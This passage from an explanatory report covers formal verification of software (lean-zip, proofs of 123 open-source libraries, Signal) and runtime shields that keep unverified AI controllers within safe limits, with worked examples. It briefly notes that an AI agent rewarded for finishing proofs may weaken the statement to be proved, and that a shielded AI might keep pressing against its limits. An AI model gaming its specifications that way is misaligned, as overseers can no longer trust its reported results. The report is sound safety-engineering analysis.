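$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime sets aside 23 bytes, and the program then reads far more data than that into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the overflow. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the flaw, so it also affected other Lean programs, even those proved correct.

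The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the labels inside a ZIP file. No theorems had been proved about it. If a label gives the size of the contents as several exabytes, the parser tries to allocate that much memory and the program crashes. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file. The same check in lean-zip would have prevented the crash and kept such files from triggering the overflow in the runtime.

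The lack of memory faults in lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than the number of runs suggests. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program, proved or not, and the unverified parser had none of its own either. The tools Claude used are also much better at detecting crashes and memory errors than at detecting wrong output. The round-trip theorem only covers files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send other files.

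### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Fisher and colleagues advised engineers against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. AI has weakened the case for that advice. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

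The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries through small test programs that each pass an input to part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem converted these tests into theorems by replacing "for each input that the fuzzer tried" with "for every input under 64 megabytes". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). Fuzzing could not establish this because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

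The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a different C library. The bugs that Claude found matter on those machines too, since the source code is largely the same, but the proofs do not carry over because a different compiler or C library can add its own faults.

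The proofs total about 180 million lines in the Rocq proof language, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A typical compiled program had 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, since a computer checks every step, but someone has to pay for the computing that produces and checks them.

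Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These fixes may be more useful to users than the theorems, because they help people on any machine.

The coverage within each library is thin. There are 239 test programs for 123 libraries, or about two per library, and the proofs do not cover functions that those programs never call. Freedom from crashes is also a weak property, since a library that never crashes can still return the wrong answer every time. Anthropic and Theorem went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format.

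Security company Zellic has started on the more common configuration, an x86 processor with glibc, and its early results show why Anthropic and Theorem chose a simpler one. Leip reports that a plain C program on this configuration runs about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches its own code. One function for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions, compared with 14 in the RISC-V version. Zellic's first published theorem assumes one specific model of processor, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash while starting up.

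*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching, in 102 days. The team found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V processor description that the proof relied on. They also found a bug in the software that translates such descriptions into Lean, which could have affected other people's proofs.

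### Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal

The messaging app Signal encrypts conversations so that only the participants can read them. Its cryptography had already been studied mathematically in depth, but a mistake in the code can undo the protection of a sound design. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proofs connecting guarantees about such a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

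AlphaProof Code is a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind. One agent writes specifications under human guidance, and others search for proofs. A proof counts only if Lean accepts it against the approved specification. The specified properties include authentication (nobody can impersonate a contact), forward secrecy (someone who steals a phone's keys today cannot read yesterday's messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft).

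The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a model of the ARM processor. This trusted text is more than twice as long as the seL4 kernel, and a mistake in it could make a theorem worthless. Later projects can reuse the processor model to verify other programs.

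EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers verified a small command-line program that uses Signal's library, libsignal, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. They did not verify the app, the rest of the library or key generation. Leaving out key generation is a serious gap, because an attacker who can predict the keys can read the messages.

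The proofs also differ in what they assume about the attacker. The main ones cover attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the encryption is hard to break. The researchers proved only that the initial exchange of keys stays secret from an attacker with a future quantum computer. That proof is symbolic, meaning that it assumes the encryption can't be broken and covers only attacks that get around it.

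DeepMind's researchers tested their specification by putting two previously fixed bugs back into copies of the program. In both cases, they obtained a proof that the faulty version violated one of the theorems. The specification is therefore strong enough to detect some real mistakes, but two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

### Where the faults were

Independent testers or hackers have attacked four of these systems after engineers verified them.

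| System | Inside the proof's scope | At the boundary | In the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS vehicles | None found | No way through to the flight controls | None found; hardware attacks ruled out |
| CompCert compiler | None found | Bugs in the front end | Bug in the hardware model |
| Three distributed systems | None found | 11 bugs in connecting code | 3 bugs in specifications, 2 in tools |
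| lean-zip | None found | Crash in the archive parser | Overflow in the Lean runtime |

The table leaves out bugs that engineers found during the proof work, such as the 11 in xv6. Finding them counts in favour of verification, because engineers normally have to fix a bug before they can finish the proof.

The empty column is good news about the trusted bases, because it means no tester found a false theorem. Boundary faults are more common in these cases but usually easier to deal with, since engineers can test the code or extend the proof to cover it. Faults in the trusted base are rarer but can affect many systems at once. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug, since fixed, that made a bogus proof appear as checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

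This record calls for caution because engineers choose what to verify. Fisher and colleagues sensibly advise them not to verify everything. Engineers tend to pick code with a clear purpose and leave out parsers, device drivers and connecting code, which would probably have more bugs anyway. That choice therefore explains part of the difference in bugs between the verified and unverified parts of a system. The compiler study suffers least from this problem because it compares similar software.

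The tests could also find only certain faults. The Red Team had only weeks, and nobody in these tests tried hardware or protocol-design attacks that fell outside the proof's model. Proofs from late 2026 are too recent to have attracted many attackers.

Most accounts also come from people with an interest in the result. Developers describe their own successes, and security companies gain customers by finding faults in other people's products. In *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Symbolic Software reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that Cryspen markets as verified, and says that Cryspen blocked its account and accused it of bad faith. This is one side of a dispute, and Cryspen published a long reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification.

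Disputes over verification claims are likely when "verified" has no fixed meaning. In October 2025 two companies announced a joint effort to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug turned up, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but gets little confidence from hearing that a system has been verified, because people mean so many different things by it. A buyer should ask to see the theorem and its assumptions.

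### Why cheaper proofs move the work to specifications

Verifying a component means deciding which property matters, writing it down precisely, modelling the machine, finding a proof and checking it. Computers have done the checking for decades. Finding the proof used to take most of the labour, as it did in the eleven person-years spent on seL4, but AI now does much of it. The xv6 proof took 102 days, including the time to invent the method, and the Signal proofs took four weeks. These projects differ too much for an exact comparison, but human effort has clearly fallen a great deal.

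Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this and argued that the challenge would shift to defining the specification. He was less worried about invalid proofs, since the checker would reject them and the AI would have to try again. The flaws since found in Lean weaken that part of his argument, although developers can repair a checker once for everyone, while each new program needs its own specification.

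Some teams already divide verification work between people and AI agents. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues verified parts of a common compression library in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026). In 1,595 sessions on one central function, AI agents constructed proofs and made changes that people had approved. The researchers kept the final say over the models and specifications.

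AI could also write the specifications, but *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence that this often goes wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but their examples are concrete. When researchers asked Claude to model how a program called Etcd keeps several computers in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. In the same benchmark, the leading models' specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real code.

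A single word can also make a formal statement wrong. One benchmark asked AI systems to translate into Lean the false statement that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is $9 \times 5 = 45$. One system's translation made $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the assumption is never true, and Lean will accept a proof of the false conclusion. A contract whose assumption fails has the same loophole. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% of the agent's statements meant what they should.

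Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the proof process won't reveal the ones that remain, because the checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement when the real one is hard to prove. Having another AI review the result helps somewhat, but in one study AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

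A specification can also be accurate but require too little. A program that ignores its input and exits at once never crashes, so it would pass the test that Anthropic and Theorem used. A compression program that copies every file unchanged satisfies lean-zip's round-trip theorem. These failures are easy to spot because the purpose of compression is well known, but with a less familiar component, a reviewer may not notice that a requirement is missing.

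Engineers can try to catch these mistakes by putting old bugs back and seeing whether the proof fails, as DeepMind did. They can also run the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results, which Tolmach and Klaus recommend as a low-effort check on the model. Converting existing tests into theorems saves people from writing specifications by hand, but the theorems then have the same gaps as the tests.

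How much work remains depends mostly on the component. Fisher and colleagues suggest that CompCert took less effort than seL4 partly because its goal is so easy to express, which is that the compiled program must behave as the source code does. A kernel has no such short description, and the seL4 specification is much longer. Making proofs easier will therefore help soonest with compilers, file formats and cryptographic protocols, where people largely agree on correct behaviour. It will help much less with a component such as a pedestrian detector, for which nobody has managed to write a specification.

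## How can a shield keep an unverified AI within safe limits?

A shield uses simple facts, such as a car's stopping distance, to filter the AI's commands before they reach the controls. An engineer can easily write down such facts, but nobody can specify a pedestrian detector well enough to prove it correct.

The shield's model can be small because engineers choose a narrow specification for it, such as "never hit anything ahead". The proof is about the shield, so it holds whatever the AI does. It gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and engineers needn't repeat it when they change the AI, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such mechanisms. This is a large advantage with neural networks, which developers retrain often.

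### The Simplex design

The idea is older than today's AI. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex controller that nobody can verify, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a rule for switching between them. Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), using an example about sorting a list.

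Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program first, through an interface that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker then makes one pass through the list to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always correct, and Sha notes that this would be true even if a human replaced the fast program.

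Machines in motion are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is the right one. The Simplex switching rule therefore checks only whether the machine would still be stable after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through, even poor ones. A car protected this way may still take the wrong exit or drive jerkily.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the plane within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The case for trusting the secondary controller rests on its simplicity and long record, not on a formal proof.

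### A shield for braking

Suppose a self-driving vehicle can see 20 metres ahead. Its backup controller can only brake until the vehicle stops. It needs 0.5 seconds to react, and the engineers assume that it then brakes at 5 m/s² or better. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, the vehicle travels $0.5v$ metres before the brakes act and at most $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ metres afterwards, so the stopping distance is

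$$D(v) = 0.5v + \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

At 10 m/s the vehicle needs $5 + 10 = 15$ metres to stop, less than the 20 metres it can see. Setting $D(v) = 20$ gives the highest speed the shield permits, about 11.9 m/s or 43 km/h. The shield blocks any command that would take the vehicle above that speed. If something comes into view at 15 metres, the same formula limits the speed to 10 m/s.

The model includes only the speed, the clear distance ahead, the reaction time and the braking rate, not how the AI plans a route or recognises a cyclist. Engineers still have to trust the sensor that measures the clear distance and the assumed braking rate, which would be wrong on an icy road. The formula also assumes that obstacles stand still, whereas an oncoming car would close part of the 20-metre gap itself.

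Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that obey the rule now and states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid it. The car is safe only if the available controls can still keep it from ever hitting the wall. The set of safe states therefore depends on the controller as well as the rule. If the backup controller braked at only 3 m/s², the speed limit in the example would fall from 11.9 to about 9.6 m/s.

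### Smoother corrections

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last safe moment and then hands over completely. For continuous motion, engineers often prefer a control barrier function, which corrects the AI's commands gradually. This is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The shield requires that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h,$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross. Out of all the commands that meet this condition, the shield picks the one closest to what the AI asked for.

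For the braking vehicle, ignoring the reaction time, a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/10$, where $d$ is the distance to an obstacle. With $k = 1$ per second, the condition limits the acceleration $u$ to

$$u \le 5\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 10 m/s and 20 metres from the obstacle, the AI may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still doing 10 m/s at 15 metres, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 10 metres it must brake at the full 5 m/s². A Simplex switch with the same model would allow any action until 10 metres and then brake at the full 5 m/s².

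The function $h$ follows from school physics for a car on a straight road, but finding a suitable one for a walking robot can be a research project. Engineers who cannot describe the safe set directly can have a computer simulate the backup controller from the state each command would produce, and accept the command only if the simulation ends safely.

### Computing the safe states

When a system has a limited number of states, a computer can work out the safe set without a formula. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this approach to reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Such an AI has to make mistakes to learn, so protection during training is especially useful.

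The computer starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that do not themselves violate the specification. It then removes every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome outside the set. This may leave other states without a safe action, so it goes through the set again:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible outcomes in } W_k \,\}.$$

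When a pass removes nothing, the computer stops. The remaining states form the safe set $W$, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in $W$.

A robot cart in a hallway that ends in a wall is a small example. The cart can move at 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per turn. Each turn, the AI can raise the speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and the cart then moves at the chosen speed. The floor is slippery, so a moving cart may slide one extra square. The grid below lists each combination of speed and free squares ahead.

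| Speed | 0 free | 1 free | 2 free | 3 free | 4 free | 5 free | 6 free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | out, pass 1 | out, pass 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | out, pass 1 | out, pass 1 | out, pass 1 | out, pass 2 | out, pass 2 | safe | safe |

With speed 2 and one free square, the cart can at best slow to speed 1. It might then slide a second square and hit the wall, so the first pass removes that state. With speed 3 and four free squares, the cart can slow to speed 2 but might slide three squares. That would leave it at speed 2 with one free square, which the first pass removed, so the second pass removes this state too. The third pass removes nothing, leaving 21 of the 28 states.

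Suppose the cart is at speed 2 with six free squares. The shield lets the AI keep that speed, because the cart would still be in a safe state, with three or four free squares at speed 2. It doesn't let the AI speed up, because the cart would then be at speed 3 with two or three free squares, and neither state is safe.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is correct and interferes as little as possible. It is correct because every safe state has at least one allowed action and every allowed action leads to another safe state, so by induction the system never leaves the safe set. It interferes as little as possible because it blocks an action only if some sequence of events consistent with the model would then lead to a violation whatever the AI does afterwards.

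Both results depend on the model allowing for everything the real surroundings can do. If the surroundings do something that the model rules out, the algorithm counts this as a win for the shield, and the proof no longer applies from then on. The model may be very rough as long as it errs on the side of allowing too much.

The paper's main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The AI opens and closes a valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, while between 0 and 1 litres flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The computer turned these facts into a game with 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could raise the level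 from 94 to 100. The model omits how energy use depends on the water level, which the AI has to learn but the shield doesn't need.

### Experiments with shielded learners

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields in four settings. In every case where they report the time, a computer built the shield in two seconds or less.

In one test, an AI learned to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield received only a list of the sides on which the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded AI never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded AI also learned faster in the water tank, though the unshielded one eventually did just as well.

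In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, an AI-controlled robot found the best route only when it submitted three actions in order of preference and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. It settled on a worse route if it submitted one action at a time or was penalised for rejected actions.

The last test used Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. The shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the AI broke neither, and its score did not change. However, the AI saw only the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level, the depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's internal state. A shield on a real submarine would have to rely on instruments, which can fail. All four settings also had short, fixed lists of actions, unlike a language-model agent that can write any text or code.

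Building shields has become easier since then. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world, so the user never has to write or read it. The tool can do this because the rules of the simulated world already exist as code. For a real warehouse or road, someone would still have to write the model and justify it.

### Shields that allow a small risk

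A shield that rules out every possible violation often blocks nearly everything. For example, if any movement on a wet floor has a one in a million chance of a fall, the only safe action is to stand still. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the risks of the available actions. For each action $a$, a computer calculates the lowest probability $p(a)$ of a violation that the AI could still achieve after taking it. The shield allows the action if

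$$\delta \cdot p(a) \le p_{\min},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the risk of the safest action and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action has a risk of 1% and $\delta$ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. With $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing.

The researchers tested this on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. A complete model of one maze has about $10^{50}$ states, since each dot may be present or gone. Dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the shield's model leaves them out and has about $10^{12}$ states. That is still too many to check at once, so the computer looked only ten moves ahead from each position and considered the ghosts separately.

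The results below come from 300 training games per maze. A player wins by collecting every dot before a ghost catches it.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

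The shield helped a great deal, but the single ghost still caught the player in 16% of games in the smallest maze. With three or four ghosts, looking ten moves ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, the share of successful runs rose from 16% to 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. The learners in both tests were simple programs that performed badly without a shield, so these gains are weak evidence of how much a shield would help a skilled AI.

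Jansen and colleagues learned the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes, so the model is an estimate. They also point out that the rule itself has a weakness, because the risk $p(a)$ assumes that the AI makes the safest choices from then on. In a run of bad choices, each decision can pass the test while the total risk grows, which can make a violation highly likely.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when a specification allows some risk, there are systems for which no shield can both block every unsafe strategy and leave every safe one alone. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard model of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance.) A shield can do both when the specification allows no risk at all.

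A variant of their example shows why. Each morning a delivery robot gets route A or route B with equal probability. Each route has a shortcut with a 2% chance of a crash, and the limit on overall crash risk is 1%. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one of the routes has a total risk of 1%, which is acceptable, while a robot that takes it on both has a risk of 2%. When a robot on route A asks to take the shortcut, the shield can't tell whether it would also have taken the shortcut on route B. The shield must therefore either block some robots that are within the limit or allow some that aren't.

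A designer can settle this in advance, for example by allowing the shortcut on route A only. Heck and colleagues build shields that make such choices using records of what the AI has tried to do. These shields allow a new action only after checking that the total risk stays within the limit. The following results are for a simulated delivery drone that ignored safety, with a crash limit of 20%.

| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
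|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Blocks all avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Adds a fixed allowance to the lowest risk at each step | 24.0% | 100% |
| New shield, built while the drone flies | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New shield, built from earlier flights | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The shield with a fixed allowance, which is closely related to the one for PAC-MAN, blocked nothing and exceeded the safety limit. The new shields stayed within the limit and allowed more than twice as many actions as the strictest shield. They use more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in these tests, and they need an exact model of the probabilities, which few real systems have.

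### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

Simplex-style shields already protect people. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. In this system, the unverified controller is the pilot, who may pass out in a tight turn or lose track of the ground.

When the system detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over from the pilot. Its backup controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. The model has to include the shape of the ground and the aircraft's performance, but not the reason the pilot has stopped flying.

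Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, by Thuloweit, describes how the pilot later visited the engineers who had tested the system.

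*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the official record of rescues from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because the manufacturer's count is more recent. AFRL also reports that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, a shield with one rule and one manoeuvre could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

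The individual rescues are convincing, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other chance of survival. But to calculate a failure rate from the number of rescues, an analyst would also need to know how often the system failed to act when it should have and how often it took over unnecessarily. AFRL cites flight tests as the reason to trust the system, so the record supports the Simplex design more than it supports formal proof.

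Keeping a pilot within safe limits is also easier than keeping an AI within them. Pilots rarely fly at the ground on purpose, and they can override the system, as Defence Blog notes. An AI rewarded for speed might repeatedly try to exceed the shield's limit, and few engineers would let it override the shield.

### What a shield costs

Cautious assumptions make a machine slower. The shield in the braking example assumes 5 m/s², but on a dry road the vehicle might manage 8 m/s². It could then drive safely at about 14.3 m/s, but the shield limits it to 11.9 m/s. The loss can be much larger. In one test by Heck and colleagues, with a slippery corridor and a pit, the strictest shield allowed only 2% of the AI's chosen actions.

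Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield whenever the AI stops making progress and tightening it afterwards. This is reasonable in a video game, but in a real machine it would reduce protection when the machine is stuck, which may be when the shield is most needed.

A series of safe commands can also make the task impossible. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most shields for cars deal with immediate dangers such as collisions. A car could avoid every collision but take so many detours that it no longer has enough energy to reach its destination. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, warn that a car that keeps waiting for a safe gap may cause a deadlock or make other drivers less predictable. Delay can be fatal when the vehicle is an ambulance, but a specification that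 covers only collisions would not count the delay as a failure.

In some states, no action is safe. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 metres in front of a vehicle doing 10 m/s. The vehicle covers 5 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 3 metres to slow down. Braking at 5 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at $\sqrt{100 - 2 \times 5 \times 3}$, or about 8.4 m/s. The guarantee has already failed, and the shield can only choose the least harmful action.

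Engineers could include pedestrians who step into the road in the model. But if someone might step out at any moment and at any distance, the algorithm removes every state in which the vehicle is moving, so the vehicle is safe but can't drive. To get a useful shield, engineers have to leave out some events that could happen, and each omission becomes an assumption of the guarantee. For example, a car maker might assume that nobody steps out within the stopping distance.

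With better information, a shield can rely on fewer such assumptions. Ma and colleagues propose using a learned world model to flag dangers, such as a spot where a pedestrian could be hidden, and a separate shield to allow or block commands. The shield could then slow the car near parked vans and let it drive faster elsewhere. Because the two are separate, the shield keeps running when the learned model makes a mistake, although it may act on wrong information.

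Finally, a shield depends on its backup controller. Sha lists three things that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the backup controller or the switching software. The backup controller must run in time, since the braking example assumes that the computer reacts within half a second. It must also work correctly despite every fault that the engineers have assumed could occur. A kernel such as seL4 can help with the first requirement by keeping the AI's software out of the shield's memory, but it does not help if the AI and the shield depend on the same faulty camera.

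A good backup controller may also be hard to find. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a railway crossing, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. The 777's designers could draw on decades of experience with the 747, but a new kind of machine has no such predecessor. For many tasks people want AI to do, such as managing a company's finances, it isn't clear what a safe state would be.

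Hobbs and colleagues add that a shield does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller it surrounds. Training an AI with a shield can leave it dependent on the shield. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, an AI could earn full reward for an unsafe choice that the shield had corrected, so it never had to learn to avoid such choices, and the shield had to stay on after training. Such an AI may spend much of its time at the edge of the safe set, where even a small error in the model can cause an accident.

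## How much does a guarantee weaken when the world model is inaccurate?

A shield's proof applies to the car in the model, but the real car may brake less sharply or skid more often. Model error is the difference between what a world model predicts and what actually happens. If engineers can put an upper bound on this error at each step, they can calculate how much the guarantee weakens.

### The step-error bound

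Take a car whose computer chooses an action ten times a second. For each action, the model gives a probability for everything that might happen next. Total variation distance measures how far these predicted probabilities $\hat P$ are from the true ones $P$:

$$d(P, \hat P) = \tfrac12 \sum_x |P(x) - \hat P(x)| = 1 - \sum_x \min\big(P(x), \hat P(x)\big).$$

The distance equals the model's largest error in the probability of any event. If the model gives a 1% chance of a skid and the true chance is 3%, the distance is 0.02. By the second form of the equation, the two distributions then overlap by 98%.

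Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on this distance at every step, and suppose the model and the real world start in the same state with the same AI. Because the distributions overlap by at least $1-\varepsilon$, we can draw the two outcomes jointly so that each has the right probabilities and they match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they match, the model and the world are in the same state again, so the AI takes the same action in both and the same argument applies to the next step. The chance that they still match after $n$ steps is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

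Now add a proof that the car in the model fails with probability at most $p$. The real car can fail only if the modelled car also fails or if the two have stopped matching, so

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le p + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The errors need not be independent, as long as the limit $\varepsilon$ holds at each step whatever happened before.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention the simplest case in a footnote. If a model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a system proved to meet its specification for $n$ steps will do so in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This is their example of how a guarantee can be adjusted for doubts about the model, but they don't work out any numbers.

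The numbers are discouraging. Suppose the proved failure probability is one in a million, the model is off by at most 1 in 10,000 per step, and the drive lasts 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. The bound is

$$0.000001 + 1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 9.5%. Improving the proof until $p$ is zero would still leave 9.5%, because nearly all of it comes from the model. The table gives the bound for other cases with the same $p$.

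| Largest model error per step | 100 steps (10 seconds) | 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 10,000 steps (17 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

For the total error over a 100-second drive to stay near 1 in 10,000, the model can be off by only about 1 in 10 million per step.

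These figures are worst cases, and the real risk may be much lower, but tightening the formula requires knowing more about the errors. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) proves that $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is the best possible limit on how far the two histories can diverge. For example, if the model assumes that the brakes never fail, but they actually fail once in 10,000 steps and each failure causes a crash, the risk of a crash over 1,000 steps reaches the bound of 9.5%. If the model is instead equally wrong about which song comes on the radio, the bound is still 9.5%, but the error adds no risk of a crash.

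The formula also treats model error as a new risk at each step, but doubt about a lasting fact should be counted only once. If engineers are 99% sure that their model is exactly right and will stay right, the remaining doubt adds 1% to the failure probability, however long the drive.

For tasks with no fixed length, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives an alternative in which the added risk is at most the error $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps. If a trip lasts 1,000 steps on average and the error is 1 in 10,000, the added risk is at most 10%.

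### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a similar result about rewards, called the simulation lemma, which bounds how far a model's estimate of total reward can be from the truth. It goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002). *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* studies how an AI can explore unfamiliar surroundings efficiently, and needs such a bound because the AI plans with a rough model.

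Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that each later step counts for less by a factor $\gamma$, such as 0.99. If the model is right about the rewards but off by up to $\varepsilon$ about what happens next, the lemma limits the error in total reward to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The limit grows with the square of this number because one wrong prediction can affect the reward at every later step, whereas a crash counts only once.

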